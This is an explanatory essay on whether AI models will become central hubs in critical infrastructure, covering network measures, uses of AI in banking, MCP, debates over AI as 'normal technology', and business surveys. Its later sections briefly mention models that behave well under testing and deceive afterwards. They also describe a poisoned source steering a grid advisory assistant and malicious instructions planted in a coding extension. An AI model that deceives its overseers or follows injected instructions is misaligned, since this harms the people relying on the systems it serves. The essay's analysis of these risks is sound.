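# Whether advanced AI systems will become central hubs in critical digital infrastructure

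## What it would mean for AI to be a central hub

Banks, hospitals, power companies and governments run on computer systems built mostly by others, and many are now adding artificial intelligence to those systems. The AI is usually a large general-purpose model, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text, code and images and can write software, read documents and operate other programs. Model providers train these models and sell access to them; the best-known models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some researchers and officials expect organisations to come to build, connect and direct their software through such models. Others expect the models to remain peripheral to systems that can run without them. Much of the disagreement is about what "central" means.

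### Critical infrastructure and digital infrastructure

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Congress adopted this definition shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), it is based on the consequences of losing a system or asset. The number of users, the cost and how advanced the technology is are not criteria.

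Officials have found the test hard to apply. The Department of Homeland Security's list of key assets grew from 160 in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear plants and dams. A later, stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, with 88 in the top tier. Part of US policy also shifted from guarding assets to maintaining functions, such as supplying electricity or network connections. Planners who take this approach add spares, backup procedures and alternative routes so that losing any one part matters less. A component can therefore stop being critical, even if it hasn't changed, once someone has arranged a substitute.

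Digital infrastructure is the shared computing and communications that other services run on, including networks, data centres, payment systems, and widely used software. Only some of it is legally classed as critical.

PHP, a programming language for building websites, is a non-AI example of such a hub. W3Techs' *Usage statistics of server-side programming languages for websites* (2026) put it on 70.2% of the websites whose language the survey firm knew, with JavaScript next at 7.2%. In October 2026 its maintainers shipped emergency fixes for two flaws that let an attacker run code on almost any server using it. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reported that websites went offline across the internet before the fix was ready, and that the EU's and Britain's cyber agencies had advised organisations to take systems down. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already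 Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, recounts that the feared wave of break-ins mostly did not come. The security firm Calif found the first flaw with help from an OpenAI model, but AI was not part of the infrastructure in this case, because the websites at risk did not need that model to serve a page.

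PHP differs from most AI services because every server holds its own copy of the language. If the foundation that maintains PHP closed tomorrow, the websites would keep running. The danger is a defect in every copy, which causes a shared failure, where several systems fail together because they rely on the same or similar components. Organisations mostly reach the leading AI models over the internet, on machines that the provider controls, so an outage there can cut them all off at once. An open-weight model, whose developer has published its files so that others can run it on their own machines, is closer to PHP.

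### Links, routes and what a map can show

Here, a hub is a component that many others depend on and that has no ready substitute, so losing it stops or misdirects them. A peripheral tool helps with a job that people or systems can still do without it.

Network researchers use "hub" more loosely, for anything with a lot of connections. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), an early map of 262 AI datasets, models and applications joined by 356 dependencies, picks out hubs in that looser sense. Maps like this consist of nodes (the things) and links (the relations between them). A node's degree is its number of links. Its betweenness measures how often it lies on the shortest route between two other nodes:

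$$B(v) = \sum_{s,t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest routes between nodes $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$. The sum is over every pair of nodes other than $v$.

Suppose six services can reach each other only through a seventh. The six form 15 pairs, and the seventh lies on the only route between each pair, so its betweenness is 15. Removing it would break all 15 connections. If every pair also had a direct link, the seventh would still have six links, but no shortest route between the others would pass through it. Its betweenness would be zero, and removing it would leave the other six connected.

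In an intermediate case, the six form a ring, each linked to its two neighbours and to the seventh in the middle. Neighbouring pairs are directly linked, so they contribute nothing. The six pairs that are two steps apart on the ring have two equally short routes, one of them through the middle, and contribute a half each. The three pairs on opposite sides have their shortest route through the middle and contribute one each.

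| How the six services connect | Degree of the seventh | Betweenness of the seventh | Pairs cut off if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only through the seventh | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| In a ring, and through the seventh | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| All directly, and through the seventh | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Degree is the same in every row, so it cannot distinguish a hub from a node that is merely convenient. Betweenness does better, but in the ring it still gives the seventh node a fairly high score, even though losing that node would only make the route slightly longer for three pairs.

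Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to the AI industry in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started from 36 model providers, gathered more than 13,000 public documents, and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds or partners with whom. After filtering, they had a network of 4,520 organisations. Google came first on both degree and betweenness. OpenAI came first on PageRank, which gives more weight to links from well-connected nodes. NVIDIA, which designs chips, had 1,817 organisations within two steps downstream, more than any other organisation. TSMC, a chip manufacturer outside the top 15 by degree, came first when suppliers were ranked by how far upstream they sit.

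So nearly everyone else can depend on a company with comparatively few links, and the question of which company is most central in AI has at least four answers. The data also cover only ties that somebody reported in public, mostly in English and mostly near the big model providers. They measure a tie's strength by how often documents report it, not by how much business it carries. A map like this can suggest candidates for hubs, but it may miss a standby contract with a second supplier that never made the news, and that contract could decide whether a failure matters. Allied bombing planners in the Second World War similarly struggled to identify the truly critical nodes of the Axis war economy, the Congressional Research Service notes, and the resilience of the wider economy often reduced the effect of strikes that had hit their targets.

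### One payment, three kinds of use

A service's dependence on AI also varies with when it uses the AI and what for. For example, suppose a bank customer sends a builder $900 on a Friday evening.

Suppose the bank's engineers had an AI model write the code for the fraud filter last spring. The filter is an ordinary program with fixed rules. For example, it might hold any payment above $500 that goes to a new recipient from a new phone. This is build-time use. The filter doesn't call the model when it checks the payment on Friday evening, so it works even if the model's provider has gone out of business. The bank still inherits any mistakes the model made, and if many banks had the same model write their filters, they may share those mistakes, much as the PHP sites shared theirs. A bank can also come to need the model regularly for build-time work. If it relies on AI to rewrite its filter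 each time fraudsters change tactics, it can do without the model for an evening, but perhaps not for a month.

Now suppose the bank sends the details of each payment to an AI model, which returns a fraud risk score. This is run-time use, meaning the model has to be available while the service is operating. If no score arrives within a second or two, the bank can let the payment through unscored, hold it, or fall back on its older rules. How much harm the outage does depends on which of these the bank has prepared. *The Invisible Backbone*, a 2026 paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a US Treasury report that financial institutions have relied on AI-based fraud detection for over a decade, which is longer than the current general-purpose models have existed. A bank that says it uses AI against fraud may be using a small model of its own or a service from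 an outside provider that could fail for hundreds of banks at once.

In coordinating use, the AI runs the process. It decides whether to check the payment's recipient against a sanctions list, ask the customer to confirm, or do neither. It chooses the order of the checks and the data each one receives, then releases or blocks the money. An AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over several steps like this is called an AI agent. If the agent stops working, the bank's checks still work, but nothing calls them. The agent could also misdirect the checks, which may be worse because nothing visibly breaks. For example, it could skip the sanctions check and release money to a sanctioned company, even though every check it did run worked correctly.

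### Which layer is the hub

"AI" can refer to several layers of a system, and they fail in different ways. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, counts everything needed to build and run an AI system as part of its supply chain, from training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to cloud providers and update channels. The layers most likely to act as hubs are the individual model, the company that provides it, the cloud provider that rents out the computers it runs on, and the software that connects models to tools.

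If the provider retires the model behind the bank's fraud score, the bank can probably move to a newer one from the same company after some testing. If the provider goes down, the bank needs a second provider, which won't help if both companies rent their computers in the same failed data centre. The connecting software can also go wrong while every model is working. According to ARI, in July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The compromised extension had 964,000 installations, and the instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error.

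Outsiders often cannot see how the layers depend on one another. In one entry in Cen and colleagues' data, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. ByteDance would lose the same capability if either the model or the cloud failed, but the remedy would differ. If the cloud is the hub and the models that run on it are interchangeable, then AI has deepened an existing dependence on the cloud, and no AI model is central in its own right.

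### Four measures, and the evidence that bears on them

Reach is how many systems or organisations use a component. Authority is what the component may do without a person's approval, from advising to acting. Replaceability is how quickly and cheaply another supplier, an older method or human staff can take over. Loss on removal is what stops working, and for how long, if the component is removed. PHP has very high reach but no authority, since it only executes what programmers wrote. It is slow to replace because somebody would have to rewrite each site built on it. If it were removed, those sites would stop working.

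An AI system's authority is hard to judge because its formal and practical authority can differ. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which a power-grid operator uses an AI assistant only for advice, and humans keep the final say. An attacker corrupts a source that the assistant consults, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a staff member who is short of time and tired of alerts accepts it. As a remedy, Thapa and colleagues propose "bounded deployment", which combines narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, human approval and a way to undo the AI's actions.

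Reach is the easiest of the four to count and the most often quoted. ARI, which holds that AI is already becoming underlying infrastructure in the United States, cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week. That is wide reach, but it doesn't show whether any agency would fail to do its job if the applications disappeared for a week. Someone who drafts memos with AI can draft them without it, more slowly. If a million people had to do that, they would lose considerable time, but no service would stop. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) raises a related objection to the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than a set amount of computation. The paper argues that such a rule can miss small systems built deep into critical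 infrastructure and catch large ones that society has barely integrated.

Interruptions are the best evidence of whether AI is a central hub. If a model or its provider fails and a critical service stops until the AI comes back, that counts strongly in favour of the hub view, more so if several unrelated organisations stop together. Reports that a utility needed months of retesting before it could change models would also count in favour, as would cases where AI moves money or switches equipment without human approval. Outages during which staff keep the service running with older methods count against the hub view, and so do companies that swap one model for another in an afternoon. Figures for spending, user numbers or the share of code that AI writes are weak evidence by themselves, because they mostly measure how widely AI is used.

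Little disruption during an outage does not prove low dependence. A hospital that copes for two hours on paper forms has not shown that it could cope for two weeks, and it may cope less well in five years, when the staff who knew the paper system have left. Self-reports can also be wrong, since an organisation may report no dependence on AI without having checked. Some of the operators who had to find out in October whether they ran PHP would presumably have answered a survey question about it wrongly a week earlier. AI may be even harder to trace, because employees also use it without approval or documentation, a practice that Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI.

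## Reasons to expect AI to become central, and reasons to doubt it

Outages and surveys can show how much organisations depend on AI today, but predicting whether they will depend on it far more in ten years also requires some theory. People who expect AI to become a hub usually make some mix of three claims: connecting it to other software is getting very cheap, one expensive model can serve many industries, and organisations that delegate more to AI outcompete those that delegate less. Sceptics dispute each claim and add that ordinary code does most fixed tasks better than an AI model can.

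### Cheaper connections

Suppose a company wants 10 applications with AI models inside them to use 50 tools, such as a customer database, a calendar and a payment system. If every pairing needs its own connecting software, engineers have to write 10 × 50 = 500 connectors. If everything follows a common standard, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 10 + 50 = 60. With 100 applications and 1,000 tools, the standard reduces the number of connectors from 100,000 to 1,100, but with a single application it doesn't reduce the number at all.

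The best-known standard of this kind is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. Take the bank's AI agent from the previous section, which is handling a $900 payment to a builder and has a sanctions database available:

1. The bank's engineers write a small program, called a server, that offers the sanctions database in the standard's format.
2. The application that contains the model connects to the server and requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in plain language and the inputs it needs. Here the description might be "looks up a person or company on current sanctions lists", and the inputs a name and a country.
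3. The application adds this information to the text it gives the model, along with the task.
4. The model outputs a structured request that names the tool and fills in the builder's details. It only generates text, so it can't run the check itself.
5. The application compares the request with the permissions the bank has set, may ask a person to approve it, and passes it to the server.
6. The server looks up the name and returns the result. The application adds this to the model's text, and the model outputs either another request or a final answer.

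The model selects a tool by matching the task to the tools' descriptions, so nobody has to write a rule for when to run the sanctions check. If the bank adds a 51st tool, its applications can find it without new code. Coordinating the tools therefore takes much less work to set up than when engineers had to program each sequence of steps. However, a misleading description can lead the model to choose the wrong tool.

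However, the sanctions server receives the same kind of request whichever model produced it, so the bank could switch its application to another provider's model without changing any of the 50 tools. OpenAI and Google also support MCP, and Anthropic handed it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in December 2025, so no single provider can easily restrict its use. An open standard may therefore make models easier to replace and shift the hub to another part of the system.

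The standard is unlikely to be a hub, since it is a document and can't go down. The figure of 60 counts the pieces of software that engineers write. Once the system is running, each application still contacts each tool directly, over as many as 500 separate links. A popular software library that implements the standard is more worrying, because a flaw in it would spread the way PHP's did. A large organisation may also want a gateway, a single program that handles all tool calls so that staff can log and restrict them. The network would then be star-shaped again, as in the previous section, with the gateway in the middle.

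A company that connects AI to other systems can also become a central hub. The blogger prue (2025) describes in *AI in Government* how Alex Karp, the head of the data contractor Palantir, has positioned the firm to profit from connecting AI to government systems as the models become commodities. If that works, agencies could switch models freely but would still need Palantir.

People who expect the model to be the hub can reply that two models that accept the same format may behave differently. After ChatGPT users objected to losing GPT-4's manner, the publisher O'Reilly reported that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had called changes in a model's personality "a whole new switching cost". A bank that switched models would mostly have to retest its system, because a new model given the same 50 tool descriptions might call the tools in a different order or skip one. On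 balance, the ease of connecting models to tools is a good reason to expect a hub somewhere in the AI system, but a weaker reason to expect it to be a particular model.

### One expensive model, many industries

The same general-purpose model can read loan applications for a bank and summarise medical records for a hospital, whereas a bank's fraud filter is no use to a hospital. Much of the model's cost is training, which the provider pays for before it has any customers. If training costs $1 billion, each customer has to cover $1 million when there are 1,000 of them, but only $10,000 when there are 100,000. Running the model also costs money, but the provider with the most customers can still charge less or spend more on its next model.

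*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) reports that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a figure it takes from Cottier and colleagues. At that rate, the cost rises tenfold in just over two and a half years and passes $1 billion by 2027. prue adds that providers also need huge private datasets and scarce specialists, and concludes that the market favours a few rich companies.

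Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a few suppliers can keep competitors out. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of entry. Both sides can be right about costs, because building the best model gets more expensive every year even as matching last year's best gets cheaper. An open-weight model that lags somewhat behind may be good enough to score payments for fraud, but may not be good enough to find flaws in a power company's software before attackers do.

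In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments could create a hub by accident. Some people who fear superintelligent AI want to license powerful models or ban open-weight ones, because officials can watch a handful of companies more easily than thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this leaves many applications relying on the same model, so one weakness exposes all of them. Their example is the spread of worms (self-copying malicious programs) through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The two camps want opposite policies, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no compromise that would satisfy both.

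Competition improves safety less if the competitors have the same weaknesses. As prue argues, the leading models share much of their design, learn from overlapping internet data and mostly run on NVIDIA's chips, so a customer with three suppliers may have fewer than three independent systems. A later section examines how often different models make the same mistakes. As a remedy, prue proposes borrowing a policy from the US Department of Defense, which from the 1960s to the 1980s required that at least two factories be able to make each critical military chip. Language models have no equivalent of a chip's exact specification, so it is harder to tell whether a second supplier's model can replace the first.

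### The pressure to delegate

A model that people use for advice and can ignore is only a peripheral tool, even if it is cheap and widely available. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why organisations may give AI more authority than they would otherwise choose to. As AI gets better at picking investments and suppliers, a firm that insists on close human oversight becomes slower than a rival that doesn't. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to workers and have few equivalents for AI. Governments come under similar pressure from rival states.

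Another proposed mechanism is anticipatory disinvestment, in which managers who expect AI to take over a task stop training people to do it, making the takeover more likely. This may be the most important of the proposed mechanisms for whether AI becomes a hub, because it removes the fallback, as when a hospital loses the last staff who knew its paper system.

One objection is that firms also suffer the consequences of their mistakes. A hospital that delegates too much to AI and harms patients faces lawsuits and regulatory action, and its competitors can learn from its mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor make this part of a general theory of how AI spreads.

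### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They distinguish the invention of new methods from the development of products, the decision to use them, and their diffusion through the economy. Diffusion is the slowest stage because firms, habits and laws have to change. When electricity reached factories, owners who simply replaced the steam engine gained little. The large gains took about 40 years, after owners had rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they trained and organised workers.

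They think AI spreads most slowly where errors are dangerous. Their earlier work collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked inputs, and none used anything like a modern language model. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis, from the health software company Epic, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so in testing the tool had partly relied on doctors having already suspected the condition.

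Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies sometimes race each other to cut corners, as steamboat operators and meatpackers once did, but say regulation ended those races by making companies bear the cost. They note that among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a reputation for caution and came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies is a small sample, and the essay itself gives social media as a counterexample, where harm is hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow. It also leaves out military AI.

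Narayanan and Kapoor expect that requiring a person to approve every AI action would usually fail, either because the person would approve actions without properly checking them or because a less careful competitor would win. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about competitive pressure. Unlike them, Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to work, including audits, live monitoring, narrow permissions and automatic stops like the ones stock exchanges adopted after the "flash crash" of 2010.

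Narayanan and Kapoor have updated their argument several times. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they distinguish deployment from diffusion, noting that almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to models that reason at length, fewer than 1% used them on a given day. They also write that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they never assumed that AI would stop improving. In a footnote, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems build better AI systems.

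The most relevant update for hubs is a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), which reports tests of models released over roughly two years. Their accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes consistency. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, so a company can give it those tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten. Standard benchmarks don't distinguish the two cases. Small error rates also add up over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, finishes 20 steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time.

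Narayanan concludes that an AI agent can currently have any two of these properties, but not all three: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and running without human involvement. An AI system that coordinated critical infrastructure on its own would need all three. If this limit holds, such systems will not be common soon, although companies could still deploy them and later regret it.

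### How the theory stands in late 2026

Narayanan's claim in the same talk that language models seemed nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" of science has aged badly. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that four months later, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Narayanan had allowed for exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics, but this was among the most famous unsolved problems in the field. The proof does fit another of his claims, that AI does best where a machine can check the answer.

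Much work on infrastructure is harder to check. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs. But they fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. The software that serves models to customers is itself digital infrastructure, so that failure rate is fairly direct evidence, and it favours the sceptics for now. So does an experiment described in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), in which expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written on open-ended problems.

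Recursive self-improvement is harder to reconcile with slow adoption. Kahn (2026) wrote in November, in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, that a report on AI speeding up AI research had unnerved many in the industry. Narayanan and his colleagues take the prospect seriously but still expect organisations to change at their own pace, because a better model doesn't shorten clinical trials or change regulations. That seems right for hospitals and power grids in the near term, but it is less convincing for the software companies that supply them, which can adopt a new model the day it comes out.

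The claim that AI will diffuse slowly is compatible with any level of AI capability, so no capability result can refute it. It could turn out to be wrong if organisations quickly let AI act in consequential settings. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no examples of this, and named the speed of adoption as something to watch.

A LessWrong post, *AI is not normal technology*, makes a different objection: impacts may arrive gradually at first without AI being continuous with earlier technologies. But AI could become a hub even if its impacts arrive slowly. Electricity is the standard example of a normal technology, and almost everything now depends on it. Factories took 40 years to adapt, but an owner who had rebuilt a plant around electric motors could not easily return to a steam engine. If organisations rebuild themselves around AI over 20 years, as Narayanan expects,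 the same reorganisation that produces the benefits will make AI difficult to remove. AI could therefore be a normal technology and still become central, though there would probably be time to decide how.

Narayanan thinks people should use that time to choose. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Unger and Narayanan reject the idea that AI inherently favours replacing workers, and call for more research on systems that help people do their jobs. In principle, a hospital with such systems would keep doctors who could work without them.

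However, the theory doesn't fully address a gap in liability. A bank pays when its own AI blocks legitimate payments, but not for the extra danger it creates by choosing the same model as every other bank. Even if each bank chooses carefully and tests its model well, the banking system can still end up with a single point of failure. Only someone who looks at all the banks together, such as a regulator, has much reason to prevent that.

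### Code that runs without the model

Sceptics also argue that many infrastructure tasks are fixed, and that ordinary code does them cheaply and in the same way every time. This argument would hold even if AI became very reliable. Suppose one call to an AI model costs a tenth of a cent. A payment network that checked 100 million payments a day would spend $100,000 daily on the model, while a filter made of fixed rules would cost almost nothing. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that nuclear reactor control needs faster reactions than people have, and that engineers handle it with narrow automated tools while staff keep control of the whole. So a sensible company might use AI only to build its systems, for example to write the filter. If most companies do this, AI could end up operating very little of the world's infrastructure, despite having built much of it.

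The reply is that somebody has to maintain the filter, and if the engineers who asked for it never understood it, they will need AI to fix it. Narayanan describes a similar "dependence spiral" in individuals, who use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and then lose what little skill they had. He also speculates that once AI can write sound programs of ten million lines, each team may get its own software instead of sharing one product with everyone else.

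That would mean fewer hubs like PHP, since a flaw in one company's software would affect only that company. But when PHP needed its emergency fix, the maintainers understood the code and could send everyone the same repair. A company with ten million lines of code that no person has read would have to find and repair its own flaws, probably within hours and probably with AI. It would depend heavily on AI in an emergency, though no one would notice this on an ordinary day. For a sense of scale, Mowshowitz reports that the computer-checked version of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17.4 million lines, which Anthropic used Claude to cut to 76,000. Mathematicians can trust a proof they haven't read because a small program checks every step, but most business software has no such check.

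The company would still own its code, though, and any sufficiently capable model could read it. The company would therefore need some AI, but not a particular model or provider. AI as a whole would be hard to do without, even if no single model were a hub. The company could switch providers if one had an outage, but switching would help much less if something affected all of them, such as a chip shortage or a security flaw in hardware they share.

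### Which catastrophes need a hub

The most familiar danger is accidental shared failure. The first *International AI Safety Report* discusses this under single points of failure. Yoshua Bengio and nearly 100 other experts wrote the report with the backing of 30 countries and published it in January 2025. A few companies dominate the market for general-purpose AI. If critical sectors such as finance and healthcare rely on a small number of their systems, a bug or vulnerability in one system could cause failures in many places at once. Market shares alone don't establish that these sectors rely on so few systems.

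An outage of this kind requires a hub, because organisations would switch to a substitute if they had one ready. To be catastrophic, the outage would probably also have to last for days or hit several interdependent services, such as power, communications and payments.

Hacker and colleagues distinguish the failure of one widely used model from the correlated failure of several, as when banks with similar models all sell at once and deepen a market fall. prue imagines several governments whose AI systems, built by different companies on similar data, all misread minor military drills as preparation for war and advise a hostile response. prue admits that the scenario is somewhat absurd, but it illustrates the conditions for correlated failure well. The danger comes from the similarity of the models and from officials who have stopped questioning them, even though no system goes down and no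 one model is central.

The second danger is that a hub attracts attackers, because one break-in reaches everything connected to it and victims with no substitute are slower to disconnect. But an attacker mainly needs access to many systems and permission to act on them, which a tool can have without being a hub. Programmers could work without the Amazon Q coding assistant described in the previous section, yet compromising it gave the attacker a path to its users' machines. Narrow permissions would limit this kind of attack whether or not AI becomes a hub.

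Another risk is misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. In their view, organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones, so a system that misreads instructions would fail long before it controlled anything critical. This is a good answer to the worry that an AI will take orders too literally, but a weaker one to the worry that it will behave well under testing and differently afterwards. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they treat the second worry as an engineering problem, while acknowledging that leading models have already shown some deception.

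Such a system could cause harm without being a hub, but it would need access, which it might get from its owner or by breaking in. Being a hub would make the situation worse because switching the system off would be more disruptive. Operators who suspect that a peripheral tool is misbehaving can disable it and investigate. But disabling a system that routes a country's payments would certainly disrupt them, so operators who are unsure whether the system is dangerous may wait too long.

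People could gradually lose influence even if AI systems never become hubs. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting or boycotting, but Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' need for people may matter more, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

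If AI does most of the work, states no longer need their citizens' labor. A state that taxes the profits of AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as is true of some states that live on oil revenue today. Economic remedies can weaken citizens politically. If governments taxed AI and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. People might stay comfortable for a long time while their influence shrank. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses had outbid them. This could happen even if no AI system sought power and each one did exactly what its owner asked.

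If 50 companies each sold an interchangeable model and any customer could switch in an afternoon, none of the models would be a hub by the definition in the previous section. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could still continue, because customers would be replacing one AI worker with another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as a risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event.

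The argument depends on AI becoming better than people at nearly everything, and on nobody stopping the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow, cumulative harms of a similar kind, such as inequality and the concentration of power, and consider them extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. Both measure AI's authority, and either could rise for years without an outage to draw attention to it. Keeping people who can still do the work would help with both outages and this gradual shift in authority, whereas a second AI supplier on standby, the usual remedy for a hub, would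 help only with outages.

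## Surveys of businesses and financial firms

Most surveys of AI measure how widely firms use it. A few recent ones, mainly in finance, also cover how much authority AI systems have and who supplies them. These details matter more for judging whether AI is becoming a hub.

Surveys differ widely on how many businesses use AI. Fortune (December 2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, cited Census Bureau survey figures showing that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, rising to more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, found that on average 69% of firms use it across the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They worked with central banks to ask senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The most common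 use was generating text with a language model, followed by making images and other visual content.

The executives' other answers suggest that this use is mostly shallow. More than two thirds of them used AI in a typical week, but the average was 1.5 hours. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% saw no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee. If most of these firms had rebuilt their operations around AI, more executives would probably have noticed a change in either.

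Hours of use and productivity gains are poor measures of dependence. A fraud model can score every payment a bank makes without the finance director ever opening it. The gain from adopting a system can also be much smaller than the loss when it suddenly stops. Suppose a company saves 1% of its costs by replacing its telephone operators with an automatic switchboard. If the switchboard breaks, nobody can reach the company by phone. An executive could truthfully report that the switchboard had almost no effect on productivity, even if the company can't work without it.

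The same executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.25%. The employment forecast matters most for the question of hubs, because staff who can do the work by hand are one of the main fallbacks when a system fails. A cut of 0.7% would leave nearly all of them in place, though it could still remove the few people who know how a particular process works. Employees in the United States, by contrast, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

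### Why the adoption rates differ

Yotzov and colleagues point out that estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten across recent studies. Much of the difference comes from which firms the researchers ask. The UK government's first AI adoption survey, which covered 3,500 businesses in early 2025, found that 16% used AI and 80% neither used it nor planned to, according to Technopolis Group, which helped conduct it. In finance and real estate, 21% used AI. Yet the government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* also cites a rate of around 75% among financial firms, from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

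Both figures can be right. The government counted finance together with real estate and sampled businesses of all sizes, while 68 of the 118 firms in the regulators' 2024 survey were banks. Large firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of small ones, so the mix of firm sizes in a survey has a big effect on its result. For example, an economy might have 900 firms of 5 people each, 15% of which use AI, and 100 firms of 500 people each, 75% of which use AI. The adoption rate would be 21% if every firm counted equally and 70% if firms were weighted by number of employees.

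Survey results also depend on how questions are worded. In a survey of 1,320 micro and small British businesses, 21% used AI regularly but only 6% had embedded it in daily work across the business, according to SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI*. Surveys of workers give different numbers. Britain's Office for National Statistics cites research in which 43% of American workers and around 36% of British workers said in early 2026 that they used generative AI for their jobs. The American figure is well above the Census figure for businesses. Large employers account for some of the gap, and staff who use AI without their employer's knowledge may account for more.

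ONS figures also suggest that AI is spreading to new firms faster than existing users are finding new uses for it. The Next Web reports that 18% of UK businesses were using language models, the most widely used type of AI, by June 2026, while the average number of AI types used by businesses with any AI had risen only from 1.4 to 1.6. This number is a rough guide to how deeply a business uses AI, because a company that ran its orders, accounts and deliveries through a single language model would count as using only one type.

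The second wave of the UK government survey comes closer to asking about dependence. For the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between January and April and spoke to 50 of them again at length. The topics include how important AI tools are to the business and how much human input or oversight they get. Asking about importance is better than asking about use, but it still mixes up how much a business values a tool with how much it depends on it. A design agency might call its image generator very important because it saves 20 hours a week, even though its designers can still draw. A payment company that relies on a small identity-checking model might call it unimportant because nobody has thought about it since it was installed.

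A representative sample of businesses also contains very little critical infrastructure. The department's seven case studies are a hotel, a coach company, a fashion retailer, a design agency, an outdoor play charity, an event venue and an arts organisation. All seven could depend heavily on AI without endangering public safety or the economy. Even if the few companies that clear payments or run the power grid depended on AI completely, the national average would not noticeably change. Surveys of a single critical sector are therefore more informative, and the most detailed recent ones cover finance.

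### The UK regulators' survey

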